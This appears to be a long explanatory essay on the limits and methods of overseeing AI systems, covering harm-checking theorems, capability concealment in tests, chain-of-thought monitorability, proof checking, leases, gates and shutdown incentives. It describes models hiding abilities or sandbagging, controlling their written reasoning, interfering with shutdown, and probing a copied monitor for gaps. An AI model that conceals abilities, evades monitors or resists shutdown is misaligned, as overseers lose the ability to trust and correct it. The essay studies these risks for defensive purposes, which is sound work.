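The standard reply is that the theorem rules out a method that is right about every program, but not one that is right about the programs someone wants to run. Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can control advanced AI, pointed out in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs". Programmers can write programs that are easy to check. If a program always stops within 1,000 steps, a checker can simulate it to the end. A checker can also answer "don't know", and the overseer can refuse to run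 anything it doesn't clear. This checker can avoid ever approving a harmful program, but it will reject some harmless ones.

One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples supports this reply. A busy beaver is a program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before halting. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is a busy beaver, and in 2016 there were about 40 programs with only five internal states that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024, however, an online collaboration settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

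The theorem is also about prediction. A monitor that watches the program run, like those Schneider studied, doesn't need to determine whether T halts. It can stop the program just before the harmful step if it recognises that step.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledged that engineers can verify restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling, but argued that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. This is a judgement about usefulness, which the theorem does not establish. It may well be right if the goal is to prove in advance everything a general-purpose AI system will do in the world. But an overseer can leave the system unrestricted and still be strict about its outputs, for example by accepting only software that comes with a proof.

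### From "not every system" to "no system"

Yampolskiy (2024) argues more broadly, in *On monitorability of AI*, that advanced AI cannot be monitored. He defines monitorability as the ability to observe, understand and predict a system's behaviour well enough to identify advanced capabilities and possible harms, and to intervene before they occur. His reasons are that individually safe parts can interact in unforeseen ways, people react much more slowly than machines, and the systems are too complex for people to understand. He thinks the conclusion also holds if the monitor is another AI system.

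This sets a very demanding standard. A monitor could fail to predict some of a system's capabilities and still catch nearly all of its harmful actions. Slow human reactions matter less if the system has to wait for approval, although waiting makes it less useful. Complexity and unpredictability are good reasons to expect monitoring to be difficult, but they do not prove that every monitor must fail or establish how often one would. The argument is strongest for decisions that overseers make before they can observe any behaviour, such as whether to train a larger model. A dangerous ability might then appear without warning and do harm the first time the system uses it.

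Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes a similar claim about alignment, the goal of making AI systems act according to human intentions or values. Part of the argument is that neural networks are hard to verify. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Checking even simple properties of such a network is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Most language models are transformers, and for one type of transformer the problem is harder still.

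Each unit either passes its number on or blocks it, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far more than any computer could examine one by one. Katz and colleagues proved the NP-completeness result in 2017, but they also verified several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks of this size, using a method that could rule out most combinations without examining them. The theorem shows that some networks are hard to verify, but it doesn't establish whether a particular network is.

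Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that narrow goals can be achieved under restricted conditions. The results support the conclusion that no general procedure can certify alignment in every situation a system might meet. The claim that alignment is "not solvable" is stronger, because a developer needs only one useful system that someone can show to be safe, and a theorem about all systems doesn't rule that out. Großmann also cites Alfonseca and colleagues as showing that no method can always decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. But their proof concerns everything a program will go on to do, and a single action can be much easier to judge.

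### What a test can and cannot show

The undecidability results apply to evaluators of any strength, but Mahran's theory concerns an evaluator that can tell fewer inputs apart than the system it is testing. Every evaluator has some inputs it cannot tell apart, and grouping these together gives a partition of all possible inputs into classes. One partition is finer than another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other does, and some that the other does not.

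In Mahran's example, the inputs are 20 worked solutions. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. The evaluator reads only the final answer, so it sees ten classes of two solutions each. It gives an "echo test", in which it sends a solution and accepts any reply that looks the same to it, meaning any reply with the same final answer. Four systems take the test:

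| System | What it perceives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concealer | reasoning and answer, but hides that it reads the reasoning | passes all 20 |
| Equal | answer only | passes all 20 |
| Weaker | answer only, and mistakes 8 for 3 | fails |
| Mixed | reasoning and answer, but mistakes 8 for 3 | fails |

The concealer always replies with a valid solution that has the right final answer. The equal does exactly the same, so the evaluator can't tell which of them reads the reasoning. The weaker system can't distinguish a valid solution ending in 3 from one ending in 8, so it has to give both the same reply. That reply can't have both answers, so the system fails at least one of the two tests. The mixed system fails for the same reason, although it also detects something the evaluator misses.

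If the evaluator tries every input, a pass shows that the system perceives at least as much as the evaluator, but not how much more. Treating failure as a sign of concealment would be counterproductive here, because it would flag the two systems that make honest mistakes and never the one that is concealing something.

If we add a second evaluator that reads only the reasoning, the two together can distinguish all 20 solutions. If the concealer keeps replying with valid solutions, it fails the ten tests in which the reasoning is flawed, but so does the equal. The evaluators still can't tell whether the concealer is unable to read the reasoning or unwilling to show that it can. If it cooperated, it would pass, which would prove that it has the ability. Behaviour can therefore show that an ability is present but not that it is absent. As Mahran points out, anyone who argues from behaviour alone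 that an AI system lacks a dangerous ability has to assume that the system was cooperating.

The theorem makes several idealised assumptions:

- **No memory.** Each reply depends only on how the system perceives the current input.
- **Exact perception.** The system either distinguishes two inputs or it doesn't. If it replies at random to a pair it confuses, it can pass both tests with a probability of up to 1/4. Repeating the pair ten times reduces this to less than one in a million.
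- **Complete testing.** The evaluator catches a weaker system only if it happens to test a pair that the system confuses. Mahran does not estimate how many tests that would take.
- **Skilled concealment.** A concealer has to know how the evaluator perceives things and be able to work out suitable replies. The theorem proves that such replies exist, but a real system might not find them.

There is also a problem with applying the reassuring half of the theorem to language models. Any system that can repeat its input word for word can respond differently to every input, so in Mahran's terms it already perceives every distinction. When such a system gives a wrong answer, it is usually because it can't solve the problem. Perceiving a distinction is necessary for some tasks but not enough for any of them, so the system may pass the echo test and still be incompetent at every real task.

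An overseer can avoid the theorem's limit by changing the system or using evidence that the system does not control. Mahran discusses experiments by Tice and colleagues, who added random noise to the weights of language models. Models that were deliberately underperforming sometimes improved, while the others got worse. The theorem does not apply to this test because changing a model's weights makes it a different system.

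Mahran also proves that if a system controls one source of evidence and the evaluator checks it against others, the system can hide only what all the others miss. Suppose an AI system writes an account of its work, and a separate log records which files it opens. If the system falsely denies opening a file, the evaluator can catch the lie by checking the log. But the system can still lie about why it opened a file, because the log doesn't record that.

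### Filters and the October 2026 refutation

Limited computing power can also put an evaluator at a disadvantage. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that if time-lock puzzles exist, then for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of computing time to solve, even with extra processors. Variants of the theorem instead assume that one-way functions or public-key encryption exist.

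All of these assumptions are unproved, and in October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a different unproved assumption about what computers cannot do quickly. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true or false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. It held that the time needed grows at least as fast as 2^(εn) for some fixed ε above zero. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain, the new algorithms reduce the exponent from a multiple of n to a multiple of

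n × log log n / √(log n)

This is only slightly less than exponential. With base-2 logarithms, the factor multiplying n halves only when n rises from about 65,000 to more than 10⁷⁷.

The refutation leaves the filtering theorem intact. Breaking its assumptions would take far faster algorithms for the particular problems that cryptography uses. The best-known time-lock puzzle, for example, would fail if someone could quickly factor a large number into primes. Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, applied the new method to factoring and greatly improved the best guaranteed running time for algorithms that use no randomness, but the methods that codebreakers already use are much faster in practice. Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, dismissed rumours that someone had broken RSA, a widely used form of encryption based on factoring.

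### Checking work that one could not do

Other theorems show that a weaker party can check some of a stronger party's work. In the late 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to check a matrix multiplication. Suppose an AI system claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. The checker picks a random column r of n zeros and ones, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. If C is correct, the two always match.

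If C is wrong, they differ at least half the time. Suppose the true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system returns 51 in place of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | True product times r | Returned matrix times r | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | no |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | yes |

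The same reasoning works for a matrix of any size. Suppose C has a wrong entry in column j. Once the checker has chosen the rest of r, changing its jth number from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch in that entry's row by the size of the error, so the mismatch can be zero for at most one of the two choices. Each round therefore misses the error with a probability of at most 1/2, and the chance that 30 rounds all miss it is at most 1/2³⁰, or less than one in a billion.

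Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns by the schoolbook method takes a trillion steps. The 30 rounds of checking take about 9 billion, less than 1% of the work. The check never rejects a correct answer, and the guarantee holds however capable the system is, as long as the system commits to C before the checker chooses r. If the system could predict r, it could construct a wrong matrix that passes.

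### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof extends this idea to much harder questions. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that has limited time but can make random choices. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and no prover can convince it of a false one except with a small probability.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that such a verifier can check any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if settling it would take an astronomical amount of time. One such claim is that the first player can force a win in a complicated board game with a limited number of moves. Computer scientists write this result as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows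 no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

The main tool is the sum-check protocol. Suppose the prover claims that g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy sums to 11 over the four inputs where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up the terms for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x open, and sends the result, 5x + 3. The verifier checks that its values for x = 0 and x = 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11.
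2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 7. The prover must now justify the value of 5x + 3 at that point, which is 38. It sends g(7, y) = 10y + 14, and the verifier checks that the values for y = 0 and y = 1, which are 14 and 24, add up to 38.
3. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 4, and calculates g(7, 4) directly. The result is 54, which matches 10 × 4 + 14, so the verifier accepts.

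If the prover had claimed a total of 12, it would have had to send a false formula in place of 5x + 3. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the two formulas would almost certainly disagree at the random value of x. The prover would then have to defend another false claim in the next step, and would eventually face a calculation the verifier can do itself.

The verifier could have added up the four terms in this example directly, but a sum over 100 variables has about 10³⁰ terms, and the verifier still needs to evaluate the formula only once. In the full protocol, all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. If that prime is near 2⁶¹ and no variable has a power above 3, the verifier accepts a false claim with a probability of less than one in a quadrillion. The protocol applies to logic because 1 and 0 can represent "true" and "false", and multiplication can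 represent "and". A sum like this one can then count the solutions to a logical puzzle. Shamir's proof adds further steps to cover the rest of PSPACE.

The result is consistent with Mahran's theorem because the verifier learns whether a claim is true, not what the prover is unable to do. A prover that fails to give a proof might be unwilling rather than unable. For the hardest problems, even an honest prover would need an impractical amount of computation. The claim also has to be mathematically precise, so the protocol can't directly settle whether a business plan would harm anyone.

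### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using a debate between two AI systems to help a weaker judge with less precise questions. Suppose the systems disagree about the sum of 1,048,576 numbers. One states its total and the total for each half of the list. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong. Its opponent picks a half to dispute, and the process repeats. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up.

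If both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can decide any question in PSPACE this way. A judge who only reads a written argument from one side is limited to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. But there are several gaps between this theorem and a debate about, say, whether a new computer system is safe:

- **Finding the mistake.** An honest debater may know that a conclusion is wrong without being able to say which step is at fault. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020 as "obfuscated arguments". Irving and others have since designed debates that avoid it for some kinds of argument, but not for all.
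- **The judge.** The theorem assumes that the judge gets the last small step right. People and language models can misjudge even a simple point, especially if a debater is good at persuasion.
- **The opponent.** Each debater must want to expose the other's mistakes. Two copies of one model might share the same blind spots, or cooperate against the judge.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A written proof needs no opponent if a computer can check every step. In the programming language Lean, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. A reader can therefore accept the proof without trusting its author, even if the author is far more capable than the checker.

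On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof had 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed within a week and also passed computer checks.

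Readers of such a proof can skip most of it, but they have to check that it proves the right statement. The proof of Rousseau's factoring result is about 35,000 lines long, and the statement a reader has to check is 13 lines long.

AI systems can also write proofs about software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. Such work used to be extremely slow. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. A capable system that writes the proofs itself can speed up verification, which Alfonseca and colleagues had dismissed as too restricted to help with superintelligence.

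The remaining difficulty is to state the right property. Suppose an overseer asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the overseer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Even then, the proof might not rule out a program that sorts correctly and secretly sends a copy of the list to someone else.

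One of Anthropic's results shows how specific a real guarantee can be. It proves that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V, a type of computer chip, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or wrong results that cause no crash.

Nobody has defined "does no harm" as precisely as mathematicians have stated the Riemann hypothesis, but overseers can precisely define many narrower properties, such as which files a program may change. If the AI system might be working against its overseers, they should themselves write the statements to be proved, because a valid proof of a badly chosen statement could give them false confidence.

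### How oversight of current models is changing

Overseers of current AI models rarely have proofs to check. They mostly look at a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. According to *Monitoring Monitorability* (ICML 2026), monitors that read this reasoning do better than those that see only actions. In the paper's tests, leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable.

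The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published two assessments of such methods in 2026. *Loss of Oversight*, published in May by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 experts and a review of research. It found that current methods largely work, but depend on features of today's models that may not last, such as reasoning in readable text and a limited ability to recognise tests. It identified more than 20 ways oversight could deteriorate, and found that newer methods, such as examining a model's internal states, were not yet mature enough to make up for the loss. The experts disagreed about some important questions, including whether future models will do most of their reasoning internally instead of in text.

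By December some of this deterioration was measurable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested models before their release for *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) and found that many of the features that make them monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a general trend in which models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when told to. The tests of control used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models do this without being told to.

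In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this lack of control as reassuring. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) linked better general training to better reasoning without written steps, and found that some later stages of training can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers called these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

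In Mahran's terms, written reasoning is a source of evidence that the model controls. It has been informative because models needed to write out difficult reasoning and could not easily disguise it. As both limitations weaken, overseers have to rely more on evidence that the model cannot alter. They may not know how quickly these limitations are weakening in a particular model because, as AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns, nobody routinely tracks many of the properties oversight depends on.

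## How fail-closed shutdown works and what it depends on

An overseer who cannot learn enough about a system can still refuse to let it act. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. They credited the principle to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser.

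They argued that any design will contain mistakes, and that these are easier to notice when a system lists who is allowed access than when it lists who is not. Suppose a hospital lists who may read each patient's file. If someone leaves a nurse off the list, the nurse can't open the file, complains, and gets the list corrected. If the hospital instead lists who may not read the file, and someone forgets to add a former employee, that person can go on reading it and nobody complains.

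### Machines that stop cleanly

Fail-safe defaults apply to one request at a time. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) applied a similar idea to a whole machine. A fail-stop processor halts after any internal failure, before the effects become visible outside. Other machines therefore never receive wrong answers from it and only have to handle its stopping.

A single machine can't guarantee fail-closed shutdown, because the fault may be in the part that is supposed to detect faults. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider, 1984) shows how a group of machines can approximate it. To tolerate up to k faults, k + 1 machines run the same program, and another 2k + 1 store its results. The storage machines accept a result only if every program machine sends the same one. If at most k machines are faulty, at least one program machine is working, so a wrong result always causes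 a disagreement. The storage machines then record the failure and tell the program machines to halt.

Failing closed under one fault takes two program machines and three storage machines. One working program machine is enough to expose an error, but a majority of the storage machines must work, because they must keep giving correct answers after the processor has halted. The storage machines also need a Byzantine agreement protocol, since a faulty program machine might send them conflicting results.

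Schneider pointed out that finite hardware can only approximate a fail-stop processor, because enough faults could disable all the error detection. Like a panel of monitors, the design also fails if all the copies share a flaw, because they then agree and nothing halts. This kind of redundancy stops the system cleanly after a hardware fault, but not after a bad decision.

### The two generals problem

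Suppose a system is working as designed, and its overseers want to stop it remotely over an unreliable link. They can send an order but may never find out whether it arrived.

The two generals problem describes the difficulty. Two allied generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy valley. They will win if they attack together, and a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. No plan can guarantee that they attack together, if they ever attack at all. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, by Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses, gives a short proof, which can be put as follows:

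1. Suppose some plans work, and choose one that needs the fewest delivered messages.
2. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so this general would attack even if it had been lost.
3. The generals only ever attack together, so the other general must also attack whether or not the message arrives.
4. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and a plan with one message fewer would work. This contradicts the choice of plan, unless the plan needed no messages at all.
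5. With no messages, the second general does not know that an attack is planned.

The proof applies even when every message gets through, because the generals must allow for the possibility that one did not.

An ordinary stop order is slightly easier. If the system replies "stopped" and the reply arrives, the overseers know that it received the order. If no reply arrives, they can't tell whether the network lost the order or the reply, and repeating the order any number of times doesn't guarantee that they will find out. Repetition still helps when messages are lost at random. If each message has an independent 10% chance of getting lost, ten copies of the order will all fail only once in 10 billion attempts. But an opponent who cuts the cable stops every copy, and a system working against its overseers could reply "stopped" and carry on.

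The full impossibility applies again if a replacement must take over the moment the old system stops, so that exactly one system is always in charge.

### Permission that runs out

Overseers can avoid having to deliver a stop order by granting only temporary permission, which computer scientists call a lease. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed leases for computers that keep local copies of shared files. If a computer crashes or loses contact, the file server can wait for that computer's lease to expire before changing the file. Failures then slow the system but never make it incorrect, as long as the failing machines don't misbehave arbitrarily.

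An AI system could hold a lease in the same way. Its overseers permit it to act for 30 seconds, and it has to stop when that time ends unless they have renewed the permission. They can shut it down by not renewing, without having to get a message through or receive a reply. An opponent who cuts the link causes the shutdown instead of preventing it.

This replaces an assumption about the network with one about clocks. According to *Bodega* (2025), which uses leases to keep copied data consistent, the two clocks must run at nearly the same speed but don't need to show the same time. *Nerio* (2011) assumes a maximum drift, ρ, so that in δ seconds of real time a clock advances between (1 − ρ)δ and (1 + ρ)δ seconds.

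Suppose ρ is 1%. If the system's clock runs 1% slow, the system takes 30/0.99, or about 30.3, seconds to count off a 30-second lease. The overseers' clock may run 1% fast, so they should wait until it shows about 30.6 seconds before treating the lease as over. Alternatively, the system could count only 29.7 seconds, which never takes more than 30 seconds of real time.

When the system starts counting the lease matters more than clock drift. If the renewal of a 30-second lease takes 20 seconds to arrive and the system starts counting on arrival, the lease ends about 50 seconds after the overseers sent the renewal. In *Nerio*, a machine starts counting when it sends its request, so a slow reply shortens the useful part of the lease and cannot extend it.

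Short leases limit how long a system can act without renewed permission, but they cause more unnecessary stops. Suppose a system with a 30-second lease requests a new one every nine seconds, and each request has an independent 1% chance of failing. The lease runs out only after three failures in a row, which happens about once every 105 days. If the lease were ten seconds, a single failed request would stop the system, which would happen about 96 times a day.

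Designers can also choose the wrong clock. *PaxosLease Revisited* (2026) examined two real systems whose lease timers used the computer's ordinary wall clock, even though the platforms offered clocks that only run forwards. A wall clock can jump when someone resets it. If the lease holder's clock jumps backwards, the lease lasts too long, and two machines can act as the owner at the same time. The paper also describes a flaw in the renewal rules that could produce two owners even with perfect clocks.

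An adversary might change a clock deliberately. *T-Lease* (2021) describes how an attacker who alters the time at the machine managing a group can prevent that machine from detecting that leases have expired. An AI system that controls its own timer could do something similar, so the timer should run on a machine that the system can't change.

Even a perfect lease does not undo what a system did before the lease expired. With a 30-second lease, a system that takes ten actions per second can take about 300 after its last renewal. Expiry does not recall emails the system has already sent, and a bank will still process a payment it has already accepted.

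### What shutdown depends on

A shutdown protects people only if something triggers it, every action with an outside effect passes through the point that enforces the shutdown, the system can't reach the switch, and the system's effects stop when the system stops.

With a lease, losing contact is enough to trigger shutdown. But if the link works and the overseers see nothing wrong, they will keep renewing the lease. The limits on monitoring therefore also limit shutdown, since even a perfectly reliable switch won't stop a harmful task that the monitor misses.

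Saltzer and Schroeder applied their principle of complete mediation to startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also warned designers to be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If an AI agent's permission is checked only at the start of a three-hour task, withdrawing it after ten minutes does not affect the rest of the task.

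The switch has to be out of reach because a capable system might disable it. In some published tests, AI models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism even after instructions to allow it. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, argue that any safeguard running inside an agent's own program is within the agent's reach. They describe four requirements for one that is not:

- It runs as a separate process, which the agent can query but not alter.
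- It lies on the only path between the agent and any action that matters, so the agent can't choose to skip it.
- If it is unreachable or returns an invalid answer, the action does not happen. The agent can't start without it and must stop acting if it disappears.
- Every permitted action leaves a record that outsiders can check, signed with a key that the safeguard itself does not hold.

Dobrin and Chmiel, who work for the company that built the safeguard, tested it on a system that modifies its own code. They used a program designed to look for ways out, and the safeguard blocked all 704 attempts to change the safety-critical core. With the operator's kill switch on, it blocked another 300 modifications. These results cover only the attacks they tried. The safeguard also depends on the surrounding computers and networks being trustworthy, and anyone who can overload it can stop the agent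 from working.

The last condition, that effects end with the system, is the hardest for a switch to guarantee. An agent might schedule a payment for Friday, start a job on a rented server or give instructions to another agent. Stopping the agent on Thursday does not cancel any of these. The overseers can require scheduled actions to pass the check again when they are due, and can give rented servers and other agents leases that expire with the first agent's. Neither measure helps with information the agent has already sent.

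### When a pause does not stop an action

Frameworks for building AI agents usually let a developer require a person's approval before an action, cancel a run or set a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these stop controls work in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

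The probes were very small programs with no AI model in them. Each recorded how many times an action took effect, and when, relative to a pause, rejection, cancellation or deadline. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure.

| Control | Failure | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | An action takes effect while the run is waiting for a decision | all 5 that ask for approval in advance |
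| Resuming | An action completed before the pause happens again afterwards | both versions of LangGraph, of 5 tested |
| Cancellation | An action takes effect after the user sees that the run is cancelled | all 6, in at least one configuration |
| Time limit | An action takes effect after the user sees a timeout | 3 of 6 |

CrewAI is not in the first row because it asks for human feedback only after an action. It had a different problem with time limits, keeping the user waiting past the deadline and reporting the timeout only after the action had taken effect.

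The approval failure occurs because the frameworks can run several actions at once. Suppose an agent looks up a customer and issues a refund in the same step, and an approval request pauses only the branch with the lookup. The refund still runs, so the money goes out before anyone responds to the request. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 694 actions that depended on the approval or belonged to later steps did.

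Khan argues that a framework has only three options if it runs actions in parallel and a pause stops only the branch it occurs in. It can make the other actions wait, which gives up the parallelism. It can let them proceed, which breaks the pause. Or it can send every action through a separate check that tracks whether a decision is pending. This check can be inside or outside the framework, but it can't depend on the scheduler that runs the actions.

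To see whether real models trigger the failure, Khan ran four of them on LangGraph, using three tasks chosen because they tend to cause it. An action got through during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

| Model | Runs in which an action got through |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

The differences come entirely from how the models plan. Whenever a model requested the sensitive action in the same step as another action, the sensitive action took effect during the pause. DeepSeek never requested the sensitive action in the same step as another.

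The 18% average does not estimate how often the failure happens in ordinary use. On a separate set of customer-service tasks that Khan did not write, the models usually gathered information before acting, and they never combined a sensitive action with a harmless lookup. But when Khan gave GPT-4o tasks that called for two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, but none described an action that went ahead while someone was deciding whether to approve it.

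None of this required a model trying to evade control. A system working against its overseers could deliberately combine actions in the way that defeats the pause.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair is a separate program called SoundGate. Before an action takes effect, a small piece of code around the tool submits it to the gate, which applies five rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
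2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected it, refuse it.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

With the gate, no action got through in any of the 1,200 runs. The gate also blocked the failures found in the six frameworks, and added about a millisecond to each action that changed something. The framework's scheduler still runs ahead during a pause, but it can only submit a request. Attempts to prove the rules correct exposed two bugs in the program, even though the rules look simple.

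The guarantee depends on complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, the tool will keep working unchecked, possibly without anyone noticing. Khan therefore had the operating system enforce the connection, either by running the tools in an isolated network where they can reach only the gate, or by blocking each attempt to contact any other address. A forgotten tool then fails the first time it tries to use the network, so the developer finds out. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults to a network instead of a list of files.

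Network restrictions don't cover every route. A tool could write to a shared file that another program acts on, or pass data through shared memory. In a test of three such routes, all worked without further restrictions, and a stricter operating-system policy blocked them. The overseer still has to trust the operating system and the gate, and a harmful action will still go ahead if a person approves it.

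### Would the system want to be stopped?

Another approach is to build a system that has no reason to resist its overseers. AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people stop and correct it.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied such incentives in the off-switch game, published in 2017. A robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what the person wants, but it is uncertain what that is. Suppose it assigns a 70% chance to the action being worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance to it being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, because the person blocks the action when it would be bad. The robot therefore has a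 reason not to disable the switch.

This reason weakens if the person makes mistakes or the robot becomes more confident. With these payoffs, the robot gains by deferring only if the person's error rate is below the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 70% sure should defer to anyone who errs less than 30% of the time, but one that is 99% sure should defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. The result also assumes that the robot is trying to do what the person wants, which is not true of a system that works against its overseers.

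Designers might instead try to make a system indifferent to shutdown. If a system gets 100 points for finishing its work and none for being shut down, it has an incentive to disable the shutdown button. If it gets 150 points for being shut down, it has an incentive to provoke someone into pressing the button. At exactly 100 points it has neither incentive, but it also has no incentive to repair a broken button or to make sure any new programs it writes will obey one. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues analysed proposals of this kind and found none that met all their requirements.

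Indifference is also easily lost. If the system finds a way to do slightly better work, worth 101 points, and the reward for shutdown stays at 100, it would again give up something to keep anyone from pressing the button. The reward has to match the value of continuing in every situation, including ones the designer didn't foresee.

In a 2024 paper, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved theorems showing that agents whose preferences meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the button, even when this requires a sacrifice. More patient agents will sacrifice more. Thornley suggests training agents that have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. This differs from indifference because the lack of preference persists when one of the runs is slightly improved. The extra point in the example above would therefore not give such an agent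 a reason to resist.

An overseer can't easily verify that training has produced such preferences, since a system that wanted to avoid shutdown could pretend to accept it. Dobrin and Chmiel present an external switch as a complement to work on incentives, because the switch is meant to work whether or not the system would accept shutdown.

### Pauses and halt orders in 2026

OpenAI has already had to stop some of its own work. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards successful behaviour, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

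Since the September pause, OpenAI has run its frontier training without live internet access and has had its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, which does not include the time people or monitors take to notice a problem. Cutting off the internet also reduces the number of effects that could outlast a halt.

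*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes a draft code that Microsoft published in September, which requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

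## Alternatives to shutdown and the costs of stopping

Leases and gates help an overseer stop a system reliably, but stopping isn't always the best response. Some would argue that it is the only response a capable opponent can't defeat:

1. No monitor can reliably recognise harm.
2. A strong adversary will exploit whatever the monitor misses.
3. Doing nothing is always safe.
4. Therefore the system must stop whenever there is doubt.

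### Testing the argument

The first premise is true of harm in general, but many narrower rules are easy to check. For example, a gate can check without error whether a payment exceeds $1,000, and it doesn't need to test whether the payment is harmful.

The second premise depends on how the system can search for gaps. Suppose a monitor approves one harmful action in a million, and the system can't tell in advance which one. If the overseers tolerate 1,000 blocked attempts, the system has about a 0.1% chance of getting one through. But if the system has a copy of the monitor, it can test millions of actions in private and submit only one that the monitor approves.

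The third premise is false for an aircraft in flight, among other things.

Even if all three premises were true, acting on the conclusion would not protect the overseer, because an adversary that knows what the monitor misses will choose an action that raises no doubt. If overseers can never rule out harm, the first two premises support never running the system.

The argument works much better for irreversible actions, because a wrong one can't be undone, whereas a blocked one can often go ahead later. Blocking an action also can't break a rule that only forbids certain actions. Suppose that delaying a transfer costs $1,000 and sending it to a thief costs $1 million. Blocking is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of theft exceeds about 0.1%.

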